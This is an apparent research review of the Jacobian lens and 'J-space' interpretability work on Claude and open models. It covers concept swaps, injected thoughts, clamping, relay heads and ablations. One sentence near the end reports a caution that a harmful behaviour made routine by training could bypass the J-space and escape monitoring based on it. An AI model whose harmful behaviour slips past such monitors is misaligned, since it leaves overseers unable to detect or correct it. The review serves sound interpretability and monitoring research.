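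*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that the averaging favours directions whose effects grow through the layers or persist over later positions, and stay consistent across positions and contexts. This preference isn't always strong, particularly near the output, where the Jacobian is close to the identity. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* proposes a compromise between using the Jacobian from one context and averaging it over all of them. It sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight averages with weights. A direction like *b* could then survive the averaging if its two kinds of context fell into different clusters.

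It is less clear how much of the average concerns words the model might say much later. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the Jacobian's energy is concentrated between nearby positions and at a few particular positions in the text. It treats the rest as noise and builds a lens only from the pairs of positions with the largest Jacobians. If that pattern is general, what the model "could say" is mostly what it could say soon, except for the few positions that stand out. Gurnee and colleagues also built one version of the lens from only the current position and another from only future positions, and report that their qualitative results held up.

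The three lenses were compared on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these concepts most often in all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two. In multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. Through most of the network, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. This is not a serious weakness, because a lens that only predicted the output would miss intermediate concepts that the output leaves out.

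### Why the J-space is not a linear subspace

A model has more tokens than its activations have dimensions, and Gurnee and colleagues find that the J-lens vectors typically span the whole residual stream. When they do, every activation is a weighted sum of these vectors, and only the zero vector is perpendicular to them all. Being perpendicular to every J-lens vector therefore doesn't work as a definition of what a model can't say.

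This is compatible with Shafran and Geva's finding that only about 1% of directions have a large effect on the output in any one context. Those directions change with the context, so an average over many contexts can cover far more of the space.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore use sparsity to define the J-space at a layer. It is the set of activations that are linear combinations of at most *k* J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights, where *k* is usually no more than 25. The J-space component of a vector is the nearest point in this set, and the remainder is the vector minus that component. They find the component with an approximate search called gradient pursuit.

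Three unit vectors in a plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, show the difference between combining vectors and using only one. Combinations with nonnegative weights can reach any point in the plane. For example, the unit vector at 60 degrees is the sum of the vectors at 0 and 120. If only one vector is allowed, the closest approximation to the 60-degree vector is either neighbour scaled by cos 60° = 0.5. This captures 0.5², or 25%, of the squared length and leaves the other 75% as remainder.

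The example also shows why the J-space isn't a linear subspace. When only one vector is allowed, the vectors at 0 and 120 degrees both belong to it but their sum does not. In general, the J-space is a union of cones, one for each choice of *k* tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens with *k* = 25 would give about 10¹⁰⁰ cones.

Subtracting the component along 0 degrees from the 60-degree vector leaves a remainder that points at 90 degrees. This remainder is only 30 degrees from the J-lens vector at 120 degrees, which captures 75% of its squared length. Most of the "non-J-space" part would therefore count as J-space if we decomposed it again. The problem should be smaller with 25 vectors than with one, but a remainder may still contain content that the model can put into words. This matters for experiments that steer with the two parts separately.

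The vector at 180 degrees is the opposite of the one at 0, so a single J-lens vector with a negative weight would reproduce it completely. Because the J-space excludes negative weights, it captures only 25% of that vector. A direction that makes the model less likely to say a word can therefore lie largely outside the J-space, even though it affects what the model says. The paper is slightly inconsistent about negative weights, because a distance formula in its appendix projects onto the full span of the chosen vectors, which would allow them.

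### How much of the activation the J-space holds

There are so many J-lens vectors that some will fit any activation by chance, so Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from more and more of them and compared each improvement in fit with that from an equally large set of random directions. They counted J-lens vectors as active until the next one improved the fit less than the random set did. The median count was near zero in the first third of the network and levelled off at about 25 in the middle layers.

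At that count, the J-lens vectors explained at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what the random directions explained. *J-Space* points out that this doesn't mean the J-space takes up 10% of the model's dimensions or holds 10% of its information. Variance measures how much a component moves, and a small movement along the right direction can change an answer.

The model holds fewer than 25 separate ideas at a time. After it had read only the word "shark" at the start of a list, the lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". When the lists contained unrelated words, Gurnee and colleagues found only about six of the words read so far at any comma, even after pooling the readings from all the middle layers. At a single layer they found one or two. With lists of 80 words from one category, nearly the whole category appeared after the first few words, including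 words the model hadn't read yet. The model seems to represent the category through its members instead of remembering the list.

A separate measurement uses sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild activations from a few directions in a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many have a recognisable meaning. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each feature by *WJ*_ℓ to get a score for every token. They then computed the excess kurtosis of the scores, which is near zero when the scores follow a bell curve and high when a few scores are far from the rest. A feature with high kurtosis aligns with a few J-lens vectors.

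Features that simply produce the next word also have high kurtosis, so the researchers excluded them. A feature counted as one of these if, where it was most active, the actual next token was among its top ten lens tokens more than 10% of the time. After that, the share of features aligned with the J-space peaked at about 15% of the dictionary. One aligned feature represents numerical limits and has a kurtosis of 20.9. Its top tokens are forms of "limit" in several languages, but it responds to phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model isn't about to write that word.

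The unaligned features mostly track syntax and text layout. Examples include features for the loop variable in code that counts down, the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and the section headers of papers written in Markdown. Their kurtosis is between 0.3 and 0.5, and their top lens tokens are unrelated to what the features track. A model needs such information to produce well-formed text but rarely needs to state it.

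The share of unaligned features can't be used to estimate how much a model is unable to report. The test counts a concept as outside the J-space if it is spread thinly over many tokens, even if the model could easily describe it in a sentence. Sparse autoencoders are also an imperfect guide to how a model divides its representations, and a single feature may mix content from inside and outside the J-space.

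### Noisy early layers and concepts without a one-token name

In roughly the first third of the network, J-lens readings are mostly uninterpretable. The J-lens vectors there are concentrated in a small part of the space and are nearly perpendicular to the logit lens vectors. Either the early layers contain little that the model could put into words, or the average Jacobian is unreliable so far from the output.

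Gurnee and colleagues looked for a change at the same depth without using the lens. They replaced a country name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' input vectors, and gradually shifted the balance from one to the other. In early layers, the activation moved in proportion to the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other as the balance shifted. The model evidently does something different from that depth on, so the boundary is less likely to be only an artefact of the lens. But earlier layers could still contain reportable content in a form that the lens can't decode.

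In the layers where the lens works, it can name things only with single tokens. It shows "blackmail" as "black", "photosynthesis" as "phot", and "prompt injection" as two unconnected words. It also doesn't show how concepts are related, so a reading with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't indicate which belongs to which. Some readings in the middle layers make no sense to a human reader, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or content that people fail to recognise.

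As a partial remedy for the naming problem, they built the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that stop just before the word would naturally appear. Averaging the model's activations at the end of these passages gives μ_*w*, and the word's vector is

*t_w* = (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹(μ_*w* − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages, *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Multiplying by the inverse covariance discounts directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. In the two-number example of the previous section, the same correction (with λ at zero) turns the difference of means, (2, 0), into (2, −2), which points along the probe.

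The template lens is therefore a kind of probe for contexts in which the model is about to say the word. Stein's lemma gives some reason to expect it to agree with the J-lens. If activations followed a normal distribution and the word's probability depended only on them, the average gradient of that probability would be proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ_*w* − μ). The J-lens roughly measures this gradient. Neither condition holds exactly in a real model.

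The template lens does work on longer names. Gurnee and colleagues tested both lenses on 126 prompts with an unspoken intermediate concept of one to four tokens. The J-lens was good at one-token concepts and much worse at longer ones, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. On a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the template vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors of the two names' first tokens did not produce this change.

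But the template lens sometimes skips to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. A few irrelevant words also kept appearing in its readings until the researchers removed them from the vocabulary. At the final layer, the lens's top ten words included the one the model went on to write only 67% of the time.

It also requires someone to choose the vocabulary in advance. Gurnee and colleagues' "oracle lens" avoids this by training a model to propose whole phrases whose vectors together rebuild an activation. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained 31% of the variance of activations in the assistant's turns, after a rescaling that equalises the variance of all directions. Because of the rescaling, this figure isn't directly comparable with the 10% for the J-space. Still, how much of an activation counts as expressible depends on which words or phrases the tool may use.

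### Tests on open models

The figures for the size of the J-space come from Anthropic's models, but other researchers have used the lens on many open models. Fitting it takes little data. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten texts were enough to beat the other lenses. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fitted the lens to Qwen3-VL-8B, which handles images and text, and compared the geometry of the token vectors across layers. The division between early and late layers was visible with one prompt, and 100 prompts gave almost the same pattern as 1,000.

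Murphy and Brostow (2026) made the largest comparison in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, computing J-lens vectors for 45 open models, including 23 language models from five families. They measured whether words with similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in models from other families. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the average between families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words.

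Much of that agreement already exists in the unembeddings, which score 0.64 on their own. Tracing them back to late layers raises the agreement, but tracing them back to the first layer lowers it, which fits the noisy readings from Claude's early layers.

Murphy and Brostow also tested whether the vectors have the expected effects by rotating one language model's vectors into another's activation space, using a rotation fitted on other words, and steering the second model with them. This recovered 92% of the effect of the best linear map. Rotating the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from a text-only Llama model into the image representation of a Qwen model changed the Qwen model's answer about a photograph from "dog" to "elephant". The transfer also worked in both directions between language models and 19 vision transformers that had learned only to sort images into 1,000 categories.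 For those classifiers, the "words" in the lens are the category labels. But Murphy and Brostow use "J-space" for the whole collection of J-lens vectors, without the sparsity limit, so their results support the claims about the vectors but not the claim that the sparse set is small.

The lens may need a different target in some architectures. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied the original fitting recipe to three open models, two of which pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. On those two, a lens aimed at the final state gave no usable readings. When the researchers aimed it at other points in the computation, steering along the token vectors changed the models' words and answers as predicted.

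Researchers have also begun to use the lens routinely, with varying caution about what it establishes. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) takes a lens fitted to the base version of OLMo 3 7B and applies it to later versions of the same model. The paper treats the readings as descriptions of what an activation disposes the model to say, not as evidence that the model uses the information.

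Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, used the J-lens to interpret a direction they had found by other means. The direction separates Qwen3-32B's ordinary assistant state from role-playing. They extracted it separately in 31 languages, and its cosine similarity to the English version, where 1 means the same direction, ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. The best-fitting J-lens vector was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages, and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four more. Directions that differ considerably overall can evidently have much the same nearest words.

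## Splitting a concept's representation and steering with each part

Gurnee and colleagues split representations of concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, then steered with each part separately to test whether the J-space is special. Swapping in the J-lens vector for "Rugby" makes Claude answer that it was thinking of rugby, but the model's representation of a sport contains much more than the direction for its name, and the rest might change the answer just as well.

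### Cutting a concept vector in two

The vector for a concept is the model's activation just before it replies to the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, minus the average of the same activation over 100 other concepts. The subtraction removes whatever the prompts have in common.

Next, they used 16 J-lens vectors to split the concept vector into its J-space component and a remainder. Across concepts and middle layers, the J-space component held a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance (squared length).

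A component with 6.5% of the squared length has about 25% of the length, and the remainder has about 97%, so the two parts differ less in length than in squared length. Gurnee and colleagues rescaled every push to the same size, which stretched the component nearly four times as much as the remainder. This prevents the remainder from having a larger effect just because it is longer. But it also means the experiments measure each part's effect at equal length, not how much it contributes when the model represents the concept normally.

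### Naming an item and reporting an injected thought

In the first experiment, the model had to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as a sport or a country, and then name it in one word. The basic swap replaces the activation *h* with *h* − *as* + *at*, where *s* is the unit vector for the item the model chose, *t* is the unit vector for another item, and *a* = *s*·*h*. The researchers made this change at every token position. They used only new items that were not already among the model's ten most likely answers, and counted a swap as successful if the new item reached the top five.

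Pure J-lens vectors succeeded on 88% of trials, the J-space components of the concept vectors on 59%, and the remainders on 5%. The J-space component probably does worse than the pure vector because it spreads the steering over 16 words, at most one of which is the name the researchers were looking for.

In the second experiment, researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. They prefilled the start of its reply with a claim to have detected something, so the experiment tested which concept the model would name, not whether it would notice an injection. With no injection, the model tended to say "elephant", a word that already appeared in the J-lens readout while the model was reading the question.

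When the researchers added a concept's J-space component to the user's turn, the model reported the concept correctly nearly as often as when they added the pure J-lens vector. Adding the remainder produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength, which makes it less likely that the remainder failed only because it was added too weakly.

### Why the remainder needs clamping

A remainder that produces a few reports might do so directly, or later layers might recognise the concept in it and write the concept's name into the J-space. The three-dimensional example had the same problem when a later layer copied the silent direction into the reportable one. To tell the two routes apart, Gurnee and colleagues clamped the reportable coordinates:

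1. Run the model undisturbed, and record how much of the activation lies along the concept's J-lens vectors at every layer and position.
2. Run it again with the remainder swapped in or injected.
3. During this second run, keep resetting those coordinates to their recorded values, at every layer and position, and leave everything else as the intervention made it.
4. Check whether the model still names the new concept.

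With the clamp on, the remainder's effect fell to zero in the naming experiment and nearly to zero in the injection experiment. The remainder's small influence on reports therefore seems to have passed through the J-space.

A clamp holds only the chosen coordinates, so the concept might have come back through related words outside that set. That would have preserved some of the effect, so it can't explain the result. Swaps have a different limitation. The coordinates for the original item are high in the undisturbed run, and the clamp keeps them high, so the swapped remainder has to compete with an intact "Soccer" in the J-space. The failure of the swap shows that the remainder can't override the reportable content, which is slightly weaker than showing that it has no effect.

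### Two-hop reasoning

Naming experiments can only show that the model doesn't report a concept. To test whether the concept's representation influences the model's other behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues used two-hop questions, where the model has to work out an unstated intermediate concept before it can answer. For "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs", the intermediate is "spider", and swapping its J-lens vector for that of "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

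The swap here uses a slightly more careful formula:

*h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*), with *c* = *V*⁺*h*.

The columns of *V* are the two concept directions, *V*⁺ is its pseudoinverse, and σ exchanges the two entries of *c*. The pseudoinverse matters when the directions overlap. For example, if *s* = (1, 0), *t* = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation equals *s*, its inner product with *t* is 0.6 even though it contains no separate *t* component. The pseudoinverse gives a weight of 1 for *s* and 0 for *t*, so the swap turns *s* exactly into *t*. Using the inner products as the weights instead would give (0.84, 0.32), which is still mostly *s*.

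They built each concept's representation without the lens. They averaged the activations over prompts that imply the same intermediate through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. They call the result a probe, although it is a difference of means. They split each probe using 25 J-lens vectors, which typically explained 10–15% of its variance. They counted a success only if the answer that fits the new concept became the model's top output.

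| What the researchers swapped | Naming: new item in top five | Two-hop: new answer on top |
|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with clamping | 0% | 6% |

With 90 prompts, 28% is about 25 successes and 6% is about five, so roughly four fifths of the remainder's effect depended on the J-space. The five or so successes that persisted under the clamp may reflect a real direct effect, or the concept may have come back through words that the clamp did not hold. With so few prompts, the true rate behind the 6% could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 12%.

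### Most of the representation is silent, but does it steer?

These results show that most of a concept's representation, measured by variance, hardly affects what the model reports. They don't show that this part steers behaviour, and in two-hop reasoning it hardly does unless later layers first convert it into reportable content.

The remainder did change the answers in the 28% before clamping, so the same concept's remainder might have changed the model's reasoning on some prompts without changing its reports. The experiments can't settle this because they used different vectors and success thresholds. To show that a remainder passes the two-part test, both experiments would have to use the same remainder at the same strength.

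The remainder evidently carries information about the text's actual properties, even when the J-space holds something the model has been told to imagine. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, and ran similar tests with verb tense, part of speech and capital letters. The instruction raised the name of the imagined property in the lens by several standard deviations. A probe for the property, with its J-space component removed, stayed within about one standard deviation of its baseline, whereas text that really had the property moved that probe by three to six standard deviations. If the remainder steers anything, it most likely steers routine tasks that depend on the text's actual properties, such as continuing it in the same language.

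There is independent evidence that content outside the J-space can steer a decision. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) studied what models do with an answer from an outside source, such as a calculator that reports 137 instead of 127 for 4 × 28 + 15. Llama-3.1-8B adopted the supplied value on 28 of 60 problems. Kawada and Kellis then swapped activations at layers 19 to 30 between runs where the model adopted the value and runs where it did not.

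Swapping the whole activation reduced adoption to zero, as did swapping only the part outside J-space. Swapping only the J-space part changed none of the answers. In Qwen3-8B, swapping the whole activation cut adoption from 25 problems to 13. Swapping the J-space part had no effect, and swapping the rest cut adoption to 15, a reduction 83% as large as that from the whole swap.

The J-space part apparently failed because the J-lens vectors are the wrong directions, and not only because it is a small piece of the activation. Size could matter, since a random subspace of matching size also did nothing and the rest is nearly the whole activation. But the result held with anywhere from 5 to 200 J-lens vectors, while in Llama the 25 largest sparse-autoencoder features per layer carried 75% of the effect, so a small set of directions can carry the decision.

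This is a stronger case for silent steering than the concept-vector split, but I would hesitate to call it a pass.

 

When Llama was asked before answering whether the supplied value was correct, it said yes on 58 of 60 problems under every swap, including the swaps that stopped it from adopting the value. These answers are a poor measure of what Llama could report, because nearly all of them were yes and the question was about whether the value was correct, not whether Llama would use it. When asked after answering, Llama changed its verdict to match the altered answer, but it could have read that answer in its own text. The swaps also don't show whether the rest of the activation works by rebuilding reportable content in later layers, which clamping is meant to prevent.

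### Content outside the J-space that the model can still report

"Outside the J-space" and "unreportable" also don't mean quite the same thing. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) studied sentence pairs such as "the doctor treated the nurse" and its reverse, which contain the same concepts in opposite roles. In three open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, a linear probe on the full activation identified who did what to whom almost perfectly. A probe on the J-space component performed close to chance, and worse than one on a random subspace of the same rank.

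Yet a model can answer "the doctor" when asked who did the treating. This information is missing from the J-space at the words of the sentence, but the model can evidently use it to answer a question, much as Claude can give a character count on request. A remainder that has no effect on one report may therefore hold information that the model can state when asked a different question.

Dawlah and colleagues also pushed activations along directions fitted to the roles. This changed which person the model named in two of the models, but no model's underlying assignment of roles changed more than it did under control pushes. When they removed the ten most active lens directions, Gemma-3-27B-IT was the only model whose handling of roles worsened more than its handling of other facts about the sentence. The J-space may therefore matter for this kind of structure in some models but not others.

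Some of the remainder may also represent concepts that the J-lens can't name because their names are longer than one token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) derives vectors for such concepts and swaps them between pairs of fill-in-the-blank prompts in five models. The swaps promoted the answer that fits the new concept in 28% to 61% of trials, depending on the model. A split based on single tokens would put at least part of these vectors in the remainder, even though the concepts have names and the vectors change the output.

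### Removing the heads that relay J-space content

A thought is injected in the user's turn and the model names it in its reply, so attention heads have to carry it from one position to the other. Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads that specialise in this, using only the model's weights and the J-lens vectors. They scored each head on how strongly it transmits J-lens vectors compared with random directions, and on whether it copies each vector as itself instead of mixing it up with others. They ranked the heads on each score, took the worse of a head's two ranks as its overall rank, and called the top 1% of heads in the middle layers relay heads.

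When the researchers set the relay heads' outputs to zero, the rate at which the model reported injected concepts fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers didn't lower it. At the worst-affected layers, 67% of the top 25 lens words remained after the relay heads were removed, compared with 86% for random heads. Removing the relay heads changed the model's next-token prediction on ordinary text at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

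Reporting an injected concept thus depends on a few attention heads that most ordinary text prediction doesn't need. This makes silent steering more plausible, because steering that doesn't use these heads could still work without them. But a direct test would remove the heads, steer some other behaviour, and check whether the behaviour still changes when the report does not.

### Is the result circular?

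The J-lens finds directions that raise the probability of words, so it is unsurprising that steering along them makes the model say those words. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some link to verbal report exists "by construction". Murphy and Brostow tested the strength of this link in 19 open language models. In 18 of them, adding a word's J-lens vector about halfway through the network made that word the top output for 92–100% of the words they tried. In the other, Qwen3-8B, the success rate was 52%, but it rose to 98.7% when they steered at a later layer.

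This objection applies most strongly to the naming experiment, which changes the activation right up to the position before the answer. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* finds that the effects the lens averages are concentrated between nearby positions. The objection applies less to the injection experiment, because the concept has to persist until the model's report. Injecting "lightning" into the user's turn led the model to name it in its report, but not to write the word earlier in its reply.

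Rescaling the two parts to equal length makes the problem worse. The lens tends to pick out directions with large downstream effects, and in the middle layers the next MLP layer amplifies J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions. Steering with the two parts at equal length therefore disrupts the model by different amounts, so they need the same stricter matching as random controls.

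The small share of variance is not circular in the same way. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* proves that a direction chosen by averaging Jacobians can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. The method therefore did not guarantee the 6–7% figure, which is a fact about Claude's concept vectors.

The two-hop probes address more of the objection. They come from ordinary activations, and a swap succeeds when the model produces a word such as "6" rather than the name of the swapped concept. The lens is not built to find the directions that the model reasons with. The "spider" vector might still contain a bit of "8", so that swapping it also changes the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues checked this for the pure J-lens vectors by swapping intermediates and answers at different depths. Swapping the intermediate took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%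 of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

But the split still depended on the J-lens. One part of each probe contained whatever has a large and consistent effect on words, and the other contained the rest. A useful control would be to split the same probes with a randomly rotated copy of the J-lens vectors, which keeps the angles between them but breaks their connection to words. Gurnee and colleagues used such a copy when they looked for relay heads, and found no comparably distinctive set of heads for it.

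The remainder's failure in two-hop reasoning is harder to dismiss as circular than the J-space component's success. The remainder can include directions whose effects cancel out when averaged over contexts, so it could have redirected the model's reasoning on particular prompts without any consistent effect on words. It almost never did so when the J-space was clamped.

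## Behaviour that continues when the reportable content is changed or removed

Two-hop questions may be a poor place to look for silent steering, because the model has to work out a concept and then use it in another reasoning step. Routine tasks, such as starting a new line at the right place, seem more likely to use information that never reaches the J-space. Researchers have mostly studied these tasks by changing or removing the reportable content and checking whether the behaviour continues, which does not show what the behaviour does depend on.

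### Counting the characters in a line

Some text, such as old plain-text email, has line breaks at a fixed width. To continue it properly, a model has to determine whether the next word will fit on the current line, which depends on how many characters the line already contains. The model receives tokens of varying length instead of individual characters, so it has to compute this count.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does this by adding up the lengths of the tokens and representing the total as a position on a curve in a low-dimensional part of activation space. Families of sparse features divide the curve into stretches. The paper compares these features to place cells, which are neurons in an animal's brain that respond to particular locations. Attention heads then "twist" the curve to estimate how much room is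 left on the line.

Adding a fixed direction is a crude way to change the counts, because they lie on a curve. If 40 and 60 characters were 120 degrees apart on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line between them would be only half as far from the centre as any real count. Pushing from 40 towards 60 would therefore pass through activations that don't represent a count. Wurgaft and colleagues had the same problem with the days of the week.

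In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same behaviour and representation in open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and the much smaller Pythia 410M. They report that size alone doesn't determine how well a model places line breaks.

The curve is a good candidate for silent steering because its effect on behaviour should be easy to measure. It would pass the two-part test if moving the activation along the curve changed where the model breaks the line but not the count it states.

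Gurnee and colleagues started from the reportable count instead, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took 11 passages with fixed-width lines and gave the model three tasks: continue the text, state the character count, or give the first letter of that count. They then applied a swap that replaced each number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties, at every token position. One passage gave these results:

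| Task | Number words in the lens | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | none | breaks at about the right column | same break |
| State the count | at 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the count's first letter | at more than 20 positions | F | S |

The other passages showed the same pattern. The model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial, and the swap reliably changed the two answers but not the line breaks. The model never writes a number in the first-letter task, yet number words appeared in the lens more often than when it had to state one.

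The exact counterpart of 46 is 66, so the answer of 65 was off by one. The model may represent several nearby numbers instead of a single count. When the researchers told it to count silently and gave it a line of 40 characters, the lens showed 39, 41 and 43 as well as "forty".

While the model is only wrapping lines, though, the swap barely changes the activation, because the weights it exchanges are both close to zero. Swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two J-lens vectors changes each by 0.8, but swapping weights of 0.02 and 0.01 changes each by only 0.01. The line break would therefore have stayed where it was even if a stronger false count in the J-space would have moved it. A stricter test would insert a false count at the strength the count has when the model answers the question, and check whether the lines still break at the right width.

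The experiment shows that line wrapping doesn't need a count in the J-space, but the experiment doesn't steer the count that the model uses. To combine it with the earlier study, we also have to assume that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet 4.5 count in much the same way.

Other properties of a text can guide the output without appearing in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model the same passage after asking it either to predict the next word or to name a property of the text, such as its tense or dialect. After the prediction question, the model continued a British-spelled passage with "colour", even though the property's name appeared in the lens at few or no positions. After the naming question, the name appeared at several positions. Because the researchers changed only the question, the experiment shows when labels enter the J-space but doesn't identify what controls the spelling.

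### Swapping the language of a passage

In the language experiment, the name of the passage's language appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, including those where swapping it had no effect. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language and the author that the model named, its word for "hello" (from "Hola" to "Bonjour") and the currency it gave as preceding the euro (from the peseta to the franc). Across eight passages, such answers changed to match the swap on essentially every trial, but the continuations were largely unaffected.

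The model could therefore write fluent Spanish with a false label in its J-space. But the researchers swapped the label only on the question's tokens. The passage's tokens still carried the information that the text was Spanish, both inside and outside the J-space, and attention heads could have read it from there. Swapping the label at every position, as in the counting experiment, would show whether the model needs the label anywhere.

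Gurnee and colleagues also inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage and asked the model whether the text switches languages. It answered yes with and without the swap. Since the swap makes the label match the French sentence, they take this as evidence that the model detects the foreign sentence without using the label.

However, a passage with sentences in both languages contains a switch whichever language the model takes to be the main one, so "yes" is correct either way. A passage entirely in Spanish would be a better test, because a model relying on the false "French" label might report a switch that isn't there.

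Neither task involves steering the representation that keeps the model writing in Spanish. To steer it, researchers could take the difference between the model's representations of Spanish and French, remove its J-space component, and push the activation along what remains. This would pass the two-part test if the model began to write French but still named the passage's language as Spanish.

### What a failed swap can mean

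A swap can fail because the model doesn't use the reportable content, or because the J-lens vector doesn't match the model's own representation. Gurnee and colleagues encountered both possibilities when they tested whether the same swap works for many questions. They chose four countries, four months, four animals and four number words, and asked four kinds of question about each category, such as a country's capital or continent, for 48 trials per category.

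The answer that fits the new item became the model's top output in 42 of the country trials and none of the number trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised total successes from 76 to 101 out of 192. Most failures occurred when the original item's J-lens vector was only weakly active before the swap.

The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that the vectors for number words miss. Only the first would make arithmetic a case of silent computation. The line-wrapping result is easier to interpret because the same swap changed the model's answers about the count, which shows that those vectors worked.

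In a more detailed example, Sonnet 4.5 answers 49 to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the lens shows the intermediate results 21 and 42. Replacing 21 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 made it more likely to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Swapping 4 or 17 for another number had essentially no effect, so Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition takes place outside the J-space. However, they made these swaps in the upper half of the network, and the model may have finished adding 4 and 17 before that point.

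### Imagining that a text has a different property

Instructions can also change the J-space without any editing of activations. Telling the model to imagine JavaScript as Python raised "python" in the lens but barely moved the probe for real Python. Gurnee and colleagues used 24 texts in each of the experiment's four categories. Each probe was a difference of means from which they projected out 25 J-lens directions.

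They also found the reverse pattern, in which a past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the lens ranking. Either measurement can therefore show a strong effect when the other does not.

The probe's stability under instruction is not very surprising, because a probe fitted to real Python can rely on keywords, colons and indentation, and imagining can't change which characters are in the text. The experiment separates two representations, but it doesn't test what the one outside the J-space does. The researchers didn't steer along the probe's direction or measure a behaviour that might depend on it, such as whether the model continues in JavaScript when asked to complete the code.

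### Removing the most active reportable content

Gurnee and colleagues also tried removing much of the J-space's content at once. At each token position in a band of layers, they ablated the ten most active J-lens vectors. They spared the vectors for any of the model's ten most likely next tokens in the normal run, so that the ablation would mostly remove content the model was reasoning with and leave the word it was about to write. The light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers.

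They tested the effect on fourteen tasks:

| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even under heavy ablation | multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU); picking the odd one out; finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD); classifying sentiment; judging whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA) |
| Drops well below the normal score of the smaller Haiku 4.5 | decoding a Caesar cipher; completing analogies; summarising; trivia questions (TriviaQA); multi-hop questions; translating; writing sonnets |
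| Depends on how the model answers | school mathematics problems (GSM8K), which count as two tasks: scores held up much better when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly |

Heavy ablation cut accuracy on multi-hop questions to near zero, but most predictions on ordinary text changed much less. The predictions that changed more tended to depend on an inference about the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The model still wrote fluently, but its continuation became more generic.

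Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can parse, classify and extract text without the J-space, but needs it to combine information flexibly. However, the tasks also differ in their output. The five that the model could still do require only a letter, a label or words from the prompt, while most of those it failed require new words. The ablation exempted only the next token, so it may have removed words that the model was going to write soon after, which could spoil a translation or a sonnet without affecting any reasoning.

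This can't explain all the results. The answer to a multi-hop question comes immediately, so the exemption protected it, but accuracy still collapsed. A written-out solution to a mathematics problem needs many new words, but those scores held up fairly well. Gurnee and colleagues' explanation for the mathematics result is that writing the steps down reduces the need to hold them in the J-space.

The five tasks that survived the ablation evidently don't need the ten most active J-lens vectors. About 25 are typically active at a time, so some reportable content probably remained. The ablation also can't identify or steer the representations that these tasks do use. Still, Gurnee and colleagues caution that a harmful behaviour made routine by training might bypass the J-space in the same way, so monitoring the J-space could miss it.

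### Naming a concept and avoiding it

Psychologists sometimes test awareness by asking people to avoid a response they have just been primed to give. A person can give a primed response without being aware of the prime, but deliberately avoiding the response is a sign of conscious processing.

Gurnee and colleagues adapted this test for Claude, using sentences that imply something without naming it. One describes a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower, and the model had to name either the country described or a different one. They kept the 63 items on which the model gave the implied concept a probability of at least 85% when asked to name it and at most 15% when asked to avoid it.

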